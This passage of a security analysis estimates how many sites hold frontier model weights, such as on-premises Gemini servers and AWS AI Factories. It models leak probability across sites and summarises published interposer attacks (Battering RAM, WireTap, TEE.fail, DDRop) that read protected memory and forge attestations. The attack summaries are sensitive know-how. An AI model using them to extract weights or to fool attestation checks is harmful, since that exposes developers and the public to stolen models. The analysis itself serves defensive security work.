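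Developers also keep adding partners, each of which brings more data centers and administrators. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Claude on-premises* that customers could already reach Claude, Anthropic's model, through Anthropic, Amazon or Google. OpenAI (2026) said on December 1, 2026, that its models had been running for less than six months on Bedrock, which Amazon's cloud division, AWS, uses to rent out AI models.

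Some copies of model weights are on classified networks. Shirodkar (2025), in *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises*, says that Google's Gemini models are available on the company's air-gapped product, which has no connection to outside networks and is authorized for the US government's Secret and Top Secret missions. These copies are probably better protected than a bank's, but secrecy rules might prevent the agency from telling Google about a break-in.

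This count leaves out consumer devices for now. Phones can run small models such as Google's Gemini Nano, but frontier models are far too large for them. If developers ever shipped frontier weights to phones, millions of anonymous owners would hold copies, and the argument from copy protection would apply almost unchanged.

### Gemini on customers' servers

Google announced in April 2025 that it would offer Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud, its line of systems for customers' own premises. The systems range from one server to hundreds of racks and come in connected and air-gapped versions, according to Shirodkar. By August 2025 the available models included Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). In April 2026 Google Cloud added a preview of its latest Flash models for connected customers. Flash is the faster and cheaper line, so customers' servers don't necessarily hold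 Google's most valuable weights.

Gemini on GDC keeps the model weights on the customer's premises. Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API* describes software that hosts the models on the customer's hardware, and the product's documentation lists protecting model weights in use as one purpose of the sealed hardware. An air-gapped server could not respond to queries without a local copy of the weights.

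The connected product can be installed on a single certified machine, so a site can be as small as one server, and the air-gapped version can be just as small. On April 22, 2026, Cirrascale, an American company that rents out AI computers, began offering Gemini as an air-gapped appliance. *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) describes the appliance as a Google-certified machine made by Dell, with eight NVIDIA chips and confidential computing, and its headline adds that the model will "vanish when you pull the plug". Presumably the readable weights exist only in the machine's working memory, which loses its contents without power. If so, a thief would gain little by carrying the machine off and would have to attack it while it was running.

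The term "on-premises" can be misleading here. Cirrascale (2026) says customers run Gemini within their own infrastructure "in Cirrascale data centers", so the appliance may be in a building that neither Google nor the customer owns. Dell builds the appliance, Cirrascale supports it, Google supplies the model and the customer uses it. Employees of several companies may therefore handle the appliance.

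An air gap stops hackers from reaching the machine over the internet, which is the easiest way in, but it also rules out two safeguards. The connected version shuts down after half an hour without contact with Google, which can't work for a machine that never has contact. Google also can't monitor an air-gapped machine remotely. If a customer's engineer spent a weekend attacking the processor, Google might not find out until someone inspected the machine, and perhaps not even then.

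Google does not appear to have published the number of installations. It probably knows the figure, because Dell's *A Partnership Made for Data Control* describes the license as priced per server. SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers* names five early adopters: three Singaporean government bodies, the Japanese telecommunications company KDDI and the firm Liquid C2. The list does not show how many machines they have.

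### Claude and OpenAI models in AWS AI Factories

On December 2, 2026, Amazon announced in *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations expand their use of AI* (2026) that Claude would be available on customers' premises for the first time, through a product called AWS AI Factories. The customer provides the space and power, and AWS installs and operates the chips, storage and networking. Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) reports that the same arrangement covers models from OpenAI.

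AWS states that the models run "entirely within your own data center". The chips therefore need a usable copy of the weights on site, at least while a model is running, although AWS does not say outright that the weights are there. Cornelißen found no statement about who owns this copy and nothing to suggest that a customer could take it away.

Wheatley (2026), in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments*, reports that the available Claude models are Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, plus Anthropic's strongest line, Fable, in a limited number of regions. The regional restriction may be meant to keep Anthropic's most valuable weights out of some countries, though it could have another reason. It is less clear which OpenAI models customers can get. OpenAI has published the weights of some models, but Business Quarter says the offer is for proprietary models.

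The main protection is Nitro v7, the latest version of the hardware that isolates workloads on AWS's servers. AWS says that its staff cannot log in to the host machines or read their memory. This mainly addresses the customer's concern that AWS or Anthropic could read its data. Anthropic's concern is that someone in the customer's building could read the weights, and the same barrier may well prevent that too. Сизов (2026), in *AWS вперше робить Anthropic Claude доступним локально*, reports that Amazon calls Nitro v7 one of the reasons Anthropic agreed to the arrangement. Amazon also says that AWS meets Anthropic's security requirements, but its announcement does not specify them, and Cornelißen found no independent audit of the protection. "Whether sites fail separately or together" covers how well sealed hardware has resisted people with physical access.

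Only AWS personnel may operate an AI Factory, and a customer can ask for staff of a particular nationality or with a security clearance. The building may belong to the customer or to a landlord, since AWS accepts leased space. In TechTarget's *AWS AI Factories target hybrid cloud AI infrastructure*, an analyst says a vendor needs technicians on site to install and maintain hardware at customers' data centers. They need regular access to the machines, and a thief could try to bribe or impersonate one.

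AWS should be able to see more of an AI Factory than Google can of an air-gapped server, because each AI Factory stays connected for management to a parent Region, one of the geographic areas of AWS's cloud. Cornelißen notes that neither AWS nor Anthropic describes a version that works without any connection. It is not public whether Anthropic would receive an alarm directly or hear about it from AWS.

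There is no published number of AI Factories either. Amazon names the Turkish bank Akbank, the Brazilian legal software company Forlex and the oil company Petrobras as organizations "looking to" bring Claude on-premises. Wheatley describes Akbank as already using it, but Amazon's more cautious wording is probably more reliable. AWS says an installation takes about three to six months once the data center is ready, so a customer starting from scratch in December 2026 probably wouldn't have a copy before March 2027. AWS could presumably add the models to existing AI Factories sooner.

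### What counts as one site

Sites are counted one model at a time, because a developer may send Haiku to places where it would never send Fable. The count includes every place that holds a usable copy of the model during the year in question. Copies under different guards or different administrators count separately, even if they have much in common.

| Case | Sites | What the sites share |
|---|---|---|
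| A thousand servers in one building, with the same guards and administrators | 1 | |
| One cloud account running the model in every data center of 30 regions | At least 60 | Administrators and software |
| Ten customers' appliances in one rented data center, each with its own administrators | 10 | Guards and building |
| Twenty banks, each with the same appliance in its own basement | 20 | Hardware design and vendor |
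| A forgotten backup that anyone who finds it can read | 1 | |
| An encrypted backup whose key is elsewhere | 0 | |

Amazon describes a planned installation of up to 150,000 AI chips in Saudi Arabia, in a data center built by the company HUMAIN. If the installation held a closed model, it would add one site to the count, as would Cirrascale's eight-chip appliance. The larger site may have better guards, but it also has more employees to bribe. These differences belong in the estimate of each site's risk.

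Cloud regions are harder to count because each one contains several buildings. AWS's *Global infrastructure* defines a region as a location with multiple Availability Zones, each made up of one or more data centers in separate facilities, so thirty regions contain at least 60 data centers. The number holding weights could be much lower, since a region that only forwards requests to another region needs no copy. A count of buildings also leaves out that one account manages them all. A burglar would have to choose one building, but an intruder who took over that account might reach every copy with a single login.

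An AI Factory raises the same difficulty. It has its own building and guards, so it is a separate site, but customers see it in their AWS accounts as one more Availability Zone and manage it with the usual AWS tools.

Forgotten backups are the easiest sites to leave out of a count. For example, an engineer may have copied the weights to a test server two years ago and then changed jobs. The server may have missed every security update since, and nobody may be checking its logs. It still counts as a site for as long as the model is worth stealing.

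No developer has published enough for outsiders to accurately count the sites that hold its models' weights. Between ten and a few hundred sites seems a reasonable guess for a closed model sold through several clouds and to customers who want it on-premises.

### RAND's case for fewer copies

RAND instead advises developers, in its discussion of SL2, to centralize all copies of the weights on a limited number of systems with controlled access and monitoring. It calls this a prerequisite for many other security measures. A company can't restrict who reads a copy, or notice that someone is moving it, if it doesn't know where the copy is. SL2 therefore includes monitoring of copies across the company's network, and SL3 adds dedicated devices for the weights.

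RAND's list of attack routes also includes "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data", which it groups with wrongly configured systems and weaker alternative ways to log in, under the heading of bypassing the main security system altogether. If a test server holds a copy of the weights and is less protected than the main cluster, a sensible attacker will target the test server.

The advice to centralize was meant mainly for copies inside the developer's own organization. RAND has a separate category, on-premises deployment, for cases "where a separate organization runs the model independently". AI Factories only partly fit, because the machines are in the customer's building but AWS runs them. Gemini on a customer's own server fits better.

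The developer has to ask whether the customer's machine room meets the standard it applies at its own sites. At SL3, for example, RAND wants data centers guarded or locked at all times, with frequent searches for intruders and routine, meticulous searches for unauthorized devices. A defense ministry may do all this already, but a law firm probably does not, so the developer would have to require it in the contract and find a way to check.

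### Why customers want their own copy

Developers accept the extra sites because some customers can't send their data out. Shirodkar lists regulation, national sovereignty, delay and data volume as reasons to keep data on-premises, and says organizations with these constraints previously had to make do with open-source models. Forlex's co-chief executive says on AWS's product page that Brazilian law firms have strict confidentiality duties, so many need to keep client data in their own data centers.

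Cloud services can promise not to store customers' data, but customers have to trust that promise. Data that never leaves the building is harder for the provider to misuse, so running the model on site reduces the risk to the customer's data. It also gives the developer another copy of the weights to protect. This may be a good trade for a hospital with a million patient records, since the hospital would bear little of the harm if the weights leaked.

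Closed models also compete with models that anyone can download. Сизов points out that businesses increasingly run open models on their own hardware, and that AI Factories put Claude in data centers where a closed model could not otherwise run. A developer that refused to install its model in those data centers would protect its weights better but lose some of these customers.

Resilience is a weaker reason for holding weights at many sites. A service that runs in one building stops when the building loses power, which is why AWS divides its regions among separate facilities. But a second and third site provide most of this benefit. A bank doesn't need its own copy to survive a power cut, although a factory or military base with an unreliable connection might need one.

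Governments may also want a model that a foreign company can't switch off. Cornelißen argues that AI Factories don't provide this, because AWS operates the machines, the vendors decide which models each country gets, and a customer couldn't keep the system running if these companies withdrew or an export ban stopped them. An air-gapped Gemini server should be harder to switch off from abroad, but the government would still depend on Google for new models. Only a model with published weights would give a government full control.

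### Rules on where weights may be stored

For a few months in 2025, US law seemed likely to restrict where companies could hold model weights. In January, the Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which applied export controls to model weights for the first time. It covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and exempted published weights. Companies would have needed a license to send covered weights abroad, with an exception for firms based in the United States and certain allied countries. The framework also set security conditions for storing weights abroad, which would have made data center security a legal concern as well as a commercial one.

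Companies were due to start complying with most of the framework on May 15, 2025. Two days earlier, the department announced that it would rescind the framework, told its officials not to enforce it, and promised a replacement. It had not issued one by the end of that year. Older export controls, which do not depend on the framework, restrict what companies may send to weapons programs, blacklisted firms and some foreign military users, but they set no general security standard for data centers that hold weights.

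That leaves much of the decision to private contracts. Amazon cites Anthropic's security requirements as the condition for putting Claude in a customer's building, and Anthropic can tighten or relax these as it likes. Laws on customer data push toward more sites. Wheatley reports that Akbank has to follow local rules on where its data is kept, so using Claude on that data may require a copy of the weights in Turkey.

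## How leakage probability grows with the number of sites

Suppose a developer runs a model in ten data centers and then also installs it at twenty banks. Thieves now have three times as many sites to try. If every site is equally secure and fails independently, the probability of a leak nearly triples. It could rise much more if a few of the banks are careless, and it might hardly change if the main danger is a flaw that all thirty sites share. No developer has published the risk at its sites, so the probabilities and costs used as inputs here are illustrative.

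### Independent sites

Site risk, written p, is the probability that someone extracts the weights from a given site within a year. The site holds with probability 1 − p. Sites are independent if a break at one makes a break at another neither more nor less likely. The probability that they all hold is then the product of these numbers, and the leakage probability P is what remains:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

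With ten sites at 1% each, the product is 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 0.904, so P is 9.6%. Adding the ten risks gives 10%, which is slightly too high because it counts a year with two extractions twice.

In *You Only Die Once*, the economists Heal and Kunreuther (2003) get the same result another way. They studied airlines that accept transferred baggage from one another without screening it. The chance that a transferred bag destroys a given plane is the chance that the first airline passes on a bomb, plus the chance that the first does not and the second does, and so on. Each term leaves out the cases already counted, because a plane can be destroyed only once. Leaks are similar because the weights are no longer secret after the first extraction, though a second may put them into different hands.

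| Site risk per year | 10 sites | 30 sites | 100 sites | 300 sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 9.5% | 26% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 26% | 63% | 95% |

While P is small, it is nearly proportional to the number of sites. A developer can therefore have ten times as many sites at the same overall risk if each one is a tenth as likely to leak. In the bottom row, P grows more slowly, but only because a leak is already likely.

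A developer can also start from the overall risk P it will accept and calculate the maximum risk p for each of its n sites: p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n). Keeping the overall risk across 100 sites below 5% a year requires an annual risk of about 0.05% at each site, or one extraction per 2,000 years of operation. With ten sites, the risk at each could be about ten times as high.

A risk of 0.05% may be achievable, because a thief has to beat every layer of security inside a site. RAND asks for two independent layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If the thief had a one-in-ten chance against each layer, two layers would reduce the risk to 1% and four to 0.01%. Real layers are seldom that independent, though. An administrator may have legitimate access through several of them, and RAND warns that investing heavily against one type of attack does not compensate for a gap elsewhere.

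The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* illustrates what the strictest protection would involve at every site. An SL5 network may extend over several facilities, but each must meet all the requirements. Systems with direct access to the weights belong in a "weight enclave", an isolated area that may not extend beyond one facility. The buildings follow American intelligence standards for secure rooms, with double-door entrances to stop anyone from following an employee in. Even cleared staff work in pairs in the sensitive areas. The draft covers training, research and internal use on a network with no outside connection, and its security measures would be hard to reproduce on the premises of twenty banks.

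### Years of exposure

Most models stay in use for longer or shorter than exactly a year, so it helps to replace each site's yearly probability with a rate, λ, the expected number of extractions per year. Over T years,

P = 1 − exp(−T × (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ))

where exp(x) means e, about 2.718, to the power x. For small risks the rate and the yearly probability are almost the same number. A site risk of 1% corresponds to a rate of 0.01005.

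For a given leak rate, the formula's result depends only on the total number of site-years. At a rate of 0.01 per site-year, 20 sites that hold a model for five years together have a 63% chance of a leak, the same as 100 sites that hold it for one year. A site that holds the weights for three months adds a quarter of a site-year. Deleting the weights when a customer leaves therefore limits the total, but a forgotten backup keeps adding to it.

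If the rates stay constant, the average wait for the first extraction, in years, is one divided by the total annual rate. For a hundred sites at 0.1% a year each, the average is ten years. A model that matters for only two years still has an 18% chance of being extracted in that time.

Constant rates are only a starting point, because software updates can make a site safer and thieves who study it for months can make it less safe. The rates also depend on how much someone wants the model (see "How a model's value changes the effort to steal it").

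### One weak site

If each of a hundred sites has a 0.1% risk of leaking the weights, the probability of a leak is 9.5%. If one of them is instead a neglected test server with a 10% risk, the total rises to 18.5%, because this server adds about as much risk as the other 99 sites combined.

| Change to the 100 sites | Leakage probability |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.5% |
| Halve the risk at the 99 good sites | 14.3% |
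| Bring the weak site down to 0.1% | 9.5% |
| Delete the weights from the weak site | 9.4% |

Halving the risk at 99 servers reduces the chance of a leak less than finding and wiping one other server, which is probably also a lot cheaper. This is a good argument for keeping an inventory of copies before buying better security.

A hundred equally good sites with a 1% risk each have a 63% probability of a leak, even though none of them is the weakest. The usual image of a chain with a weakest link is therefore a little misleading. When the risks are small, the leakage probability depends mainly on their sum, and a single site dominates that sum only if its risk is comparable to that of all the others together. If the same total risk were spread evenly over the 100 sites, at about 0.2% each, the leakage probability would be 18.1%, almost the same as with the bad server, but the developer would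 have no obvious site to fix first.

### When attackers are scarce

These calculations assume that each site's risk stays the same as the developer adds sites, which is doubtful for some attackers. Suppose only one foreign agency could plausibly succeed, and it can mount ten operations a year, each with a 1% chance of getting the weights. The leakage probability for the year is then 9.6% whether there are ten sites or a hundred, because extra sites give the agency more targets to choose from but not the staff to mount more operations.

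Having more sites to choose from does help the attacker. Heal and Kunreuther note that terrorists tend to attack the airlines with the weakest security, so an airline that improves its screening shifts some of the danger to other airlines. They cite the 1988 bombing of Pan Am flight 103. By their account, the attackers put the bomb on another airline's flight in Malta, presumably because security was weaker there, and it reached the Pan Am plane by baggage transfer. An agency with good information about 100 sites would likewise pick the test server, and money spent on the other 99 would have made little difference.

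The original formula fits insiders better, because each new site has its own staff. If 100 sites each give 30 people enough access to take the weights, 3,000 people could do it. If each person had a one in 100,000 chance of doing so in a given year, the yearly chance of a leak would be 3%. At one in 10,000, it would be 26%. Some experts RAND consulted insisted that the number of people authorized to access the weights be in the low tens, while others thought so large a reduction unnecessary or unworkable. A developer with 100 customer sites could meet the stricter target only if almost nobody at those sites had access to readable weights, which sealed hardware is designed to prevent.

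The effect of adding sites depends on who the likely thief is. The probability of a leak should grow almost in proportion to the number of sites when the threat is dishonest employees or criminals who attack whatever they come across. It could grow much more slowly when the threat is a few elite agencies, unless the new sites are easier to break into than the old ones.

### Sites that fail together

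Sites may also fail together because they use the same processor, software or administrators. Even if nothing is known about how failures are related, P has to lie within these bounds:

max pᵢ ≤ P ≤ min(1, p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)

P, the probability of a leak in a given year, is at least the risk at the riskiest site, because a break at any one site leaks the weights. It is at most the sum of the site risks, and it equals that sum only if no two sites ever fail in the same year. For two sites with a 10% risk each, P is 10% if they always fail together, 19% if they fail independently and 20% if they never fail together. With 100 sites at 1% each, P could be anywhere from 1% to 100%, so we can learn almost nothing about it from the site risks alone.

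For a given risk at each site, a leak is less likely if sites tend to fail together than if they fail independently. When failures cluster, several sites fail in one bad year and none in the other years, and once a secret has leaked, further failures hardly matter. Shared flaws are still a concern because they raise the risk at every site.

A simple model separates the two kinds of risk. Let c be the probability that, within the year, thieves find and use a flaw that opens all the sites, and let q be the separate risk that each site has for local reasons, such as a bribed guard. If these are all independent,

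P = 1 − (1 − c) × (1 − q)ⁿ

The table uses c = 5% and q = 0.1%, and also shows what happens when the developer halves one of them.

| | 1 site | 10 sites | 100 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 5%, q = 0.1% | 5.1% | 5.9% | 14% |
| Shared risk c halved | 2.6% | 3.5% | 11.8% |
| Local risk q halved | 5.0% | 5.5% | 9.6% |

A single site in this model has a 5.1% risk of a leak. Someone who knew only that number and assumed that sites leak independently would calculate a 99.5% probability of a leak across 100 sites, but the true figure is 14%. Mistaking shared risk for local risk can greatly exaggerate the effect of adding sites.

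With the same numbers, a developer that went from 100 sites to 10 would cut the leakage probability from 14% to 5.9%, but closing more sites could not get it below 5%. Up to about 50 sites, where the local risks add up to roughly the shared risk, halving the shared risk c lowers the leakage probability more than halving the local risk q. Beyond that, halving q lowers it more. Which option is better also depends on their costs, which may differ.

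Splitting the sites between two hardware designs can raise the risk. If half of the 100 sites switched to a second design with its own independent 5% risk, a flaw in either design would be enough to release the weights, and P would rise from 14% to 18%. Variety helps keep a service running because only some of the sites need to survive. To protect the weights, a developer would have to secure each copy with both designs, so that a thief had to break both. The section "Whether sites fail separately or together" covers the evidence on how common shared flaws are.

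### Doubt about the site risk

A developer that does not know its site risk can overestimate the leakage probability by putting its average guess into the formula. Suppose the site risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%, and is the same at all 100 sites. The leakage probability is 1% in the first case and 63% in the second, for an average of 32%. Putting the average site risk of 0.505% into the formula gives 40% instead.

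The gap arises because P levels off as site risk rises. A site risk of 1% is 100 times as high as one of 0.01%, but with 100 sites it makes a leak only about 64 times as likely. There is no such gap for a single site. Shared doubt about p works much like a shared flaw. If each site's risk were instead drawn separately, with some at 0.01% and others at 1%, the good and bad sites would average out and the gap would disappear.

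Planning only for a 32% risk would still be a mistake, because neither possible world has that risk. In one, the developer is quite safe with 100 sites, and in the other, it would be wise to close most of them. The developer should therefore be willing to spend a lot to find out which world it is in.

If a year passes without an extraction, the probability of the good case rises from 50% to 73%, and the leakage probability for the following year falls from 32% to 18%. This assumes that the developer would have noticed an extraction. If thieves can copy weights without leaving a trace, a year with no detected extraction is much weaker evidence for the good case.

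### Who pays for the security

The risk at each site also depends on how much is spent to protect it, and at a customer's site the customer may decide part of that spending. *System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian, 2004), which builds on 1983 work by the economist Jack Hirshleifer, examines what happens when several parties each protect part of a system. A city wall illustrates the possible cases. If the wall's strength depends on the sum of the builders' work, only total effort matters. If the enemy will climb over at the lowest point, the least diligent builder determines the city's safety. If there are several walls, one behind another, only the highest matters.

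Keeping the same weights at many sites is close to the case where security depends on the lowest effort, especially when a thief can choose where to attack. In Varian's model, each party benefits if the system works and pays for each unit of its own effort. A party adds effort until another unit would cost as much as it is worth, but never exceeds the lowest effort among the others, because anything above that is wasted. The party with the smallest benefit relative to its cost per unit of effort therefore determines the security of the whole system.

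If all parties have the same costs and the same stake, each chooses the level of security that would be best for the group. Nobody can leave the job to the others, as people often do when only the total effort counts. But if the parties gain equally from security and have different costs, the one with the highest cost determines the outcome. A larger group is more likely to include someone with very high costs, so in Varian's model the system becomes less reliable as the group grows. Adding customers would then make the sites less secure as well as more numerous.

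With weights, the stakes probably differ more than the costs. Suppose a bank would lose $100 million if the weights leaked from its building, while the developer and the public would lose $10 billion, and that every additional $1 million a year in security spending divides the site risk by e. Another dollar of spending then saves the bank more than a dollar as long as its site risk times its loss exceeds $1 million, so the bank stops at a risk of 1%. If it had to bear the whole $10 billion, it would keep spending until the risk fell to 0.01%, which would cost about $4.6 million more a year.

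If a hundred banks each stop at a 1% chance of leaking the weights in a year, the chance that at least one of them does is 63%. If each bank lowered its chance to 0.01%, the combined chance would fall to 1%. This would cost the banks $460 million a year in total and prevent an expected loss of about $6.2 billion, but each bank would get little of the benefit from the money it spent.

The incentive is even weaker if leaks at other sites also harm the bank, for example because criminals use the stolen model to attack its network. Its own spending then helps only in years when no other site leaks the weights. If the other 99 sites each have a 1% annual risk of a leak, that is true in 37% of years, so security is worth little more than a third as much to the bank as it would be if the bank held the only copy. Kunreuther and Heal (2003), in *Interdependent Security*, found that the incentive to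 invest can approach zero as the number of unprotected parties grows. They also found that identical parties could often settle into either of two stable states, one in which everyone invests in protection and one in which nobody does.

Contracts can change this. Varian compares two legal rules. Under strict liability, a party pays whenever the system fails, however careful it was. In the weakest-link case, this does not generally lead to the right level of effort. Under a negligence rule, a party pays only if its care fell below a set standard. If that standard is the level of care that is best for the group, each party is better off meeting it as long as the others do.

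For an AI developer, the equivalent would be a contract that requires guards, searches and audits, with damages for any customer that falls short. Fingerprints could help show which site leaked the weights. But the damages would have to be large enough to matter, and few customers could pay $10 billion or would agree to. Inspecting sites and refusing to supply weights to those that fail seems more practical, because it doesn't rely on collecting money after a disaster.

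The developer can also take the decision away from the customer. AWS operates the equipment in its AI Factories, so a company with a large business to protect is responsible for much of the security, even if the customer provides the building. This should reduce the problem of careless hosts, though it also gives the sites more in common. The developer's own incentives may also be too weak. If criminals used a stolen model to shut down hospitals, the developer would bear only part of the harm.

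### Is a leak certain in the end?

If the rate of leaks stays constant, the probability of a leak approaches 100% over time. With a total rate of 0.1 a year, it reaches 63% after ten years and 95% after thirty. Under this assumption, any model held at many sites would eventually leak, and security could only delay it.

A leak would eventually be certain if the total leak rate never fell and the secret mattered forever. Suppose instead that the rate is 0.1 in the first year and halves every year after that, perhaps because customers move to newer models and delete the old one. The rates then add up to 0.2 over all future time, so the probability of the model ever leaking is 18%. A leak would still be certain if the rate fell too slowly. For example, if it fell to a half, a third and a quarter of its original value in successive years, the sum would grow without limit, although the probability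 of a leak would only reach about 40% after a century.

Model weights also usually need protection for only a limited time. A developer may not care whether someone steals a ten-year-old model that is much weaker than what anyone can download for free. It needs to know the probability of a leak while the model still matters, and delaying a leak beyond that period may be enough. At a total rate of 0.1 a year, that probability is 18% for a model that matters for two years and 39% for one that matters for five. The exception would be a model whose abilities stay dangerous even after better models exist, such as one that can help design a biological weapon.

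### Where a site risk could come from

A more serious difficulty is that nobody knows p, and it can't be derived from the scores in RAND's report. The report rates the feasibility of 38 routes of attack from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker, but these scores are rough averages of expert opinion, and no formula converts them into probabilities. They also describe the chance that a single operation succeeds at one step toward the weights, which may fall well short of extracting them. Finally, the scores generally assume that the victim is an average technology company with basic security, and most frontier developers should be better protected than that.

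RAND points out that many attempts make at least one success more likely than a single score suggests. The same formula applies, with attempts in place of sites. If each operation has a 0.1% chance of success and attackers carry out 100 in a year, the chance of at least one success that year is 9.5%. That many attempts is realistic for some attackers. RAND describes the top cyber-capable nations as able to run standard operations more than 100 times a year, though they would hardly aim all of them at one developer.

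Past thefts don't provide a reliable figure either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, evidently not counting the leaks of LLaMA and Miqu as thefts. Suppose the industry had by then accumulated 500 site-years without a theft. At the usual 95% confidence level, the risk per site could still be as high as 0.6% a year, which would give 100 sites a 45% chance of at least one leak each year. This calculation also assumes that every theft becomes known, but many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public. Counting only known cases would therefore give too low an estimate.

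The formulas are useful even without a reliable p, because some conclusions hold for any plausible value. If the risks are local and small, doubling the number of similar sites nearly doubles the chance of a leak, whether p is 0.01% or 0.1%. The formulas also turn a vague assurance about a whole network into a specific claim about one site, which a security team can dispute. A developer that is 95% confident that 200 independent sites will keep its weights secret for three years must believe that the average site would have its weights stolen only once in about 11,700 years.

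Testing could not directly confirm a figure like that. RAND's SL4 benchmark includes automated and manual attempts to extract the weights. If testers as skilled as the real attackers failed in all 100 attempts at a site, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that an attempt there succeeds less than about 3% of the time.

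## Whether sites fail separately or together

A hacker who attacks a data center over the internet leaves traces in its logs, and each failed attempt may lead the defenders to close a gap. Someone with the machine in their own building can fail a hundred times without anyone noticing. That person could be the customer, a technician the customer lets in, or an intruder who has quietly taken over the server's software.

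*CloakLM* points out that a server loads the weights once and keeps them in its AI chips' memory for as long as the service runs. An observer can therefore capture parts of the same data repeatedly and piece them together.

A thief can also practice elsewhere. Google's on-premises product runs on a Dell server with an exact specification, and anyone with enough money can buy a similar machine, ruin it and buy another. The thief then needs the real site only for the final attempt. Whatever a thief learns from one machine probably applies to the others, which is one reason sites with the same design may not fail independently.

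Many sites have no sealed hardware. According to *CloakLM*, sealed hardware adds roughly 10 to 20% to response times, and most companies still serve models without it. On unprotected machines, an earlier attack called Hermes reconstructed neural networks exactly by monitoring the traffic between the processor and the AI chip. The experiments on sealed hardware therefore concern the better-protected sites.

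### Four attacks with a small circuit board

In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks on the sealed hardware in server processors from Intel (SGX and TDX) and AMD (SEV-SNP). Each attack used an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between the processor and the memory.

KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the University of Birmingham announced Battering RAM. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed the second attack, WireTap (SecurityWeek, *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*). Researchers at the same two universities then extended that work to newer memory in *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026). *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) followed in September 2026 with a fourth attack, which built on the Battering RAM work.

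| Attack | Products tested | Equipment cost | What the researchers obtained | Effect on AI-chip attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with older DDR4 memory | Under €50 | Access to protected memory | None reported |
| WireTap | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | The key that signs attestations | None reported |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with newer DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys on Intel; other signing keys on AMD | Passed NVIDIA's check with no protection running |
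| DDRop | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | $159 | On TDX, protected memory and forged attestations | None reported |

All four attacks need physical access to the server. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) reports that TEE.fail takes three minutes and also requires control of the operating system. A customer who administers the machine may already have that control. DDRop needs one brief visit to install the board, and the rest of the attack runs in software.

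The low prices matter because people used to think such attacks required an expensive laboratory. Chuang and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for the equipment, but they built their own from second-hand parts with tweezers and simple soldering irons. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the DDRop team is releasing its board designs and attack code. The next attacker therefore won't have to repeat the research.

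### What the attacks mean for AI chips

The attacks target ordinary processors, but AI chips depend on those processors for part of their protection. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a setup with Intel processors and NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. A remote party checks this setup by verifying two signed statements together, one from the Intel processor and one from the AI chip.

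Chuang and colleagues showed what can happen when the first statement is false. They presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own and passed the check while running AI-chip workloads without protection. One of the applications they defeated was a front end for a language model. A developer who relied on such a check alone could send its weights to a machine whose owner can read them.

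In DDRop, De Meulemeester and colleagues demonstrated two attacks that matter for weights. They read the memory of another user's protected virtual machine while it kept running normally, and they made their own virtual machine pass as a trusted one. The first attack works only in TDX's default mode, while the second also works in a stricter optional mode. The second looks more serious for a developer because the developer's server might release the weights' key to a machine that only appears to run the approved software.

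None of the four teams reported taking a frontier model, and none read weights from the memory of an AI chip. That memory may have its own weakness, because *CloakLM* says the weights are stored there unencrypted even when confidential computing is on, with access rules to keep others out. But the memory is in the same package as the chip, so reading it directly should be much harder than fitting a board into a memory slot.

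### How far one break reaches

All four attacks are general breaks, because the method works on other machines of the same design. A thief still has to reach a machine, so local guards still matter. Suppose that at each of 100 sites there is a 2% chance a year that a thief gets a few unsupervised minutes with the server. If 1% of these visits succeed, the chance of a leak from at least one site is about 2% a year. If a published method raises the success rate to 50%, that chance rises to about 63%. The sites still fail separately, at different times and through different people, but a single discovery has made all of them more likely to leak.

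A stolen attestation key can endanger more than the machine it came from. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the WireTap researchers as saying that any hacker with such a key can pose as genuine SGX hardware while running code in the open. Chuang and colleagues could likewise use one stolen key to sign false attestations on any processor. The key could come from a server that never held the weights, such as one the thief bought second-hand. If a developer released its weights to any machine with a valid Intel attestation, the thief wouldn't need to enter a deployment site.

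The developer can prevent this by accepting only listed processors in buildings it trusts. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are introducing such lists. The thief would then need a key from a listed machine, and a key taken from a processor elsewhere would not work.

Companies with separate systems can still share a flaw through a common protocol. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on a protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted connection. The protocol establishes which software a server runs but not where the server is. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none stopped an attacker from diverting data to a compromised machine. The weakness affected products from both Meta and Edgeless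 Systems.

The closest parallel to a model held at many sites is a blockchain called Secret. All of its validators, the computers that run the network, hold the same master key inside sealed hardware. Chuang and colleagues extracted a private key from one of these computers and used it to obtain the master key for the whole network, without having to touch any other validator.

### What the manufacturers promise

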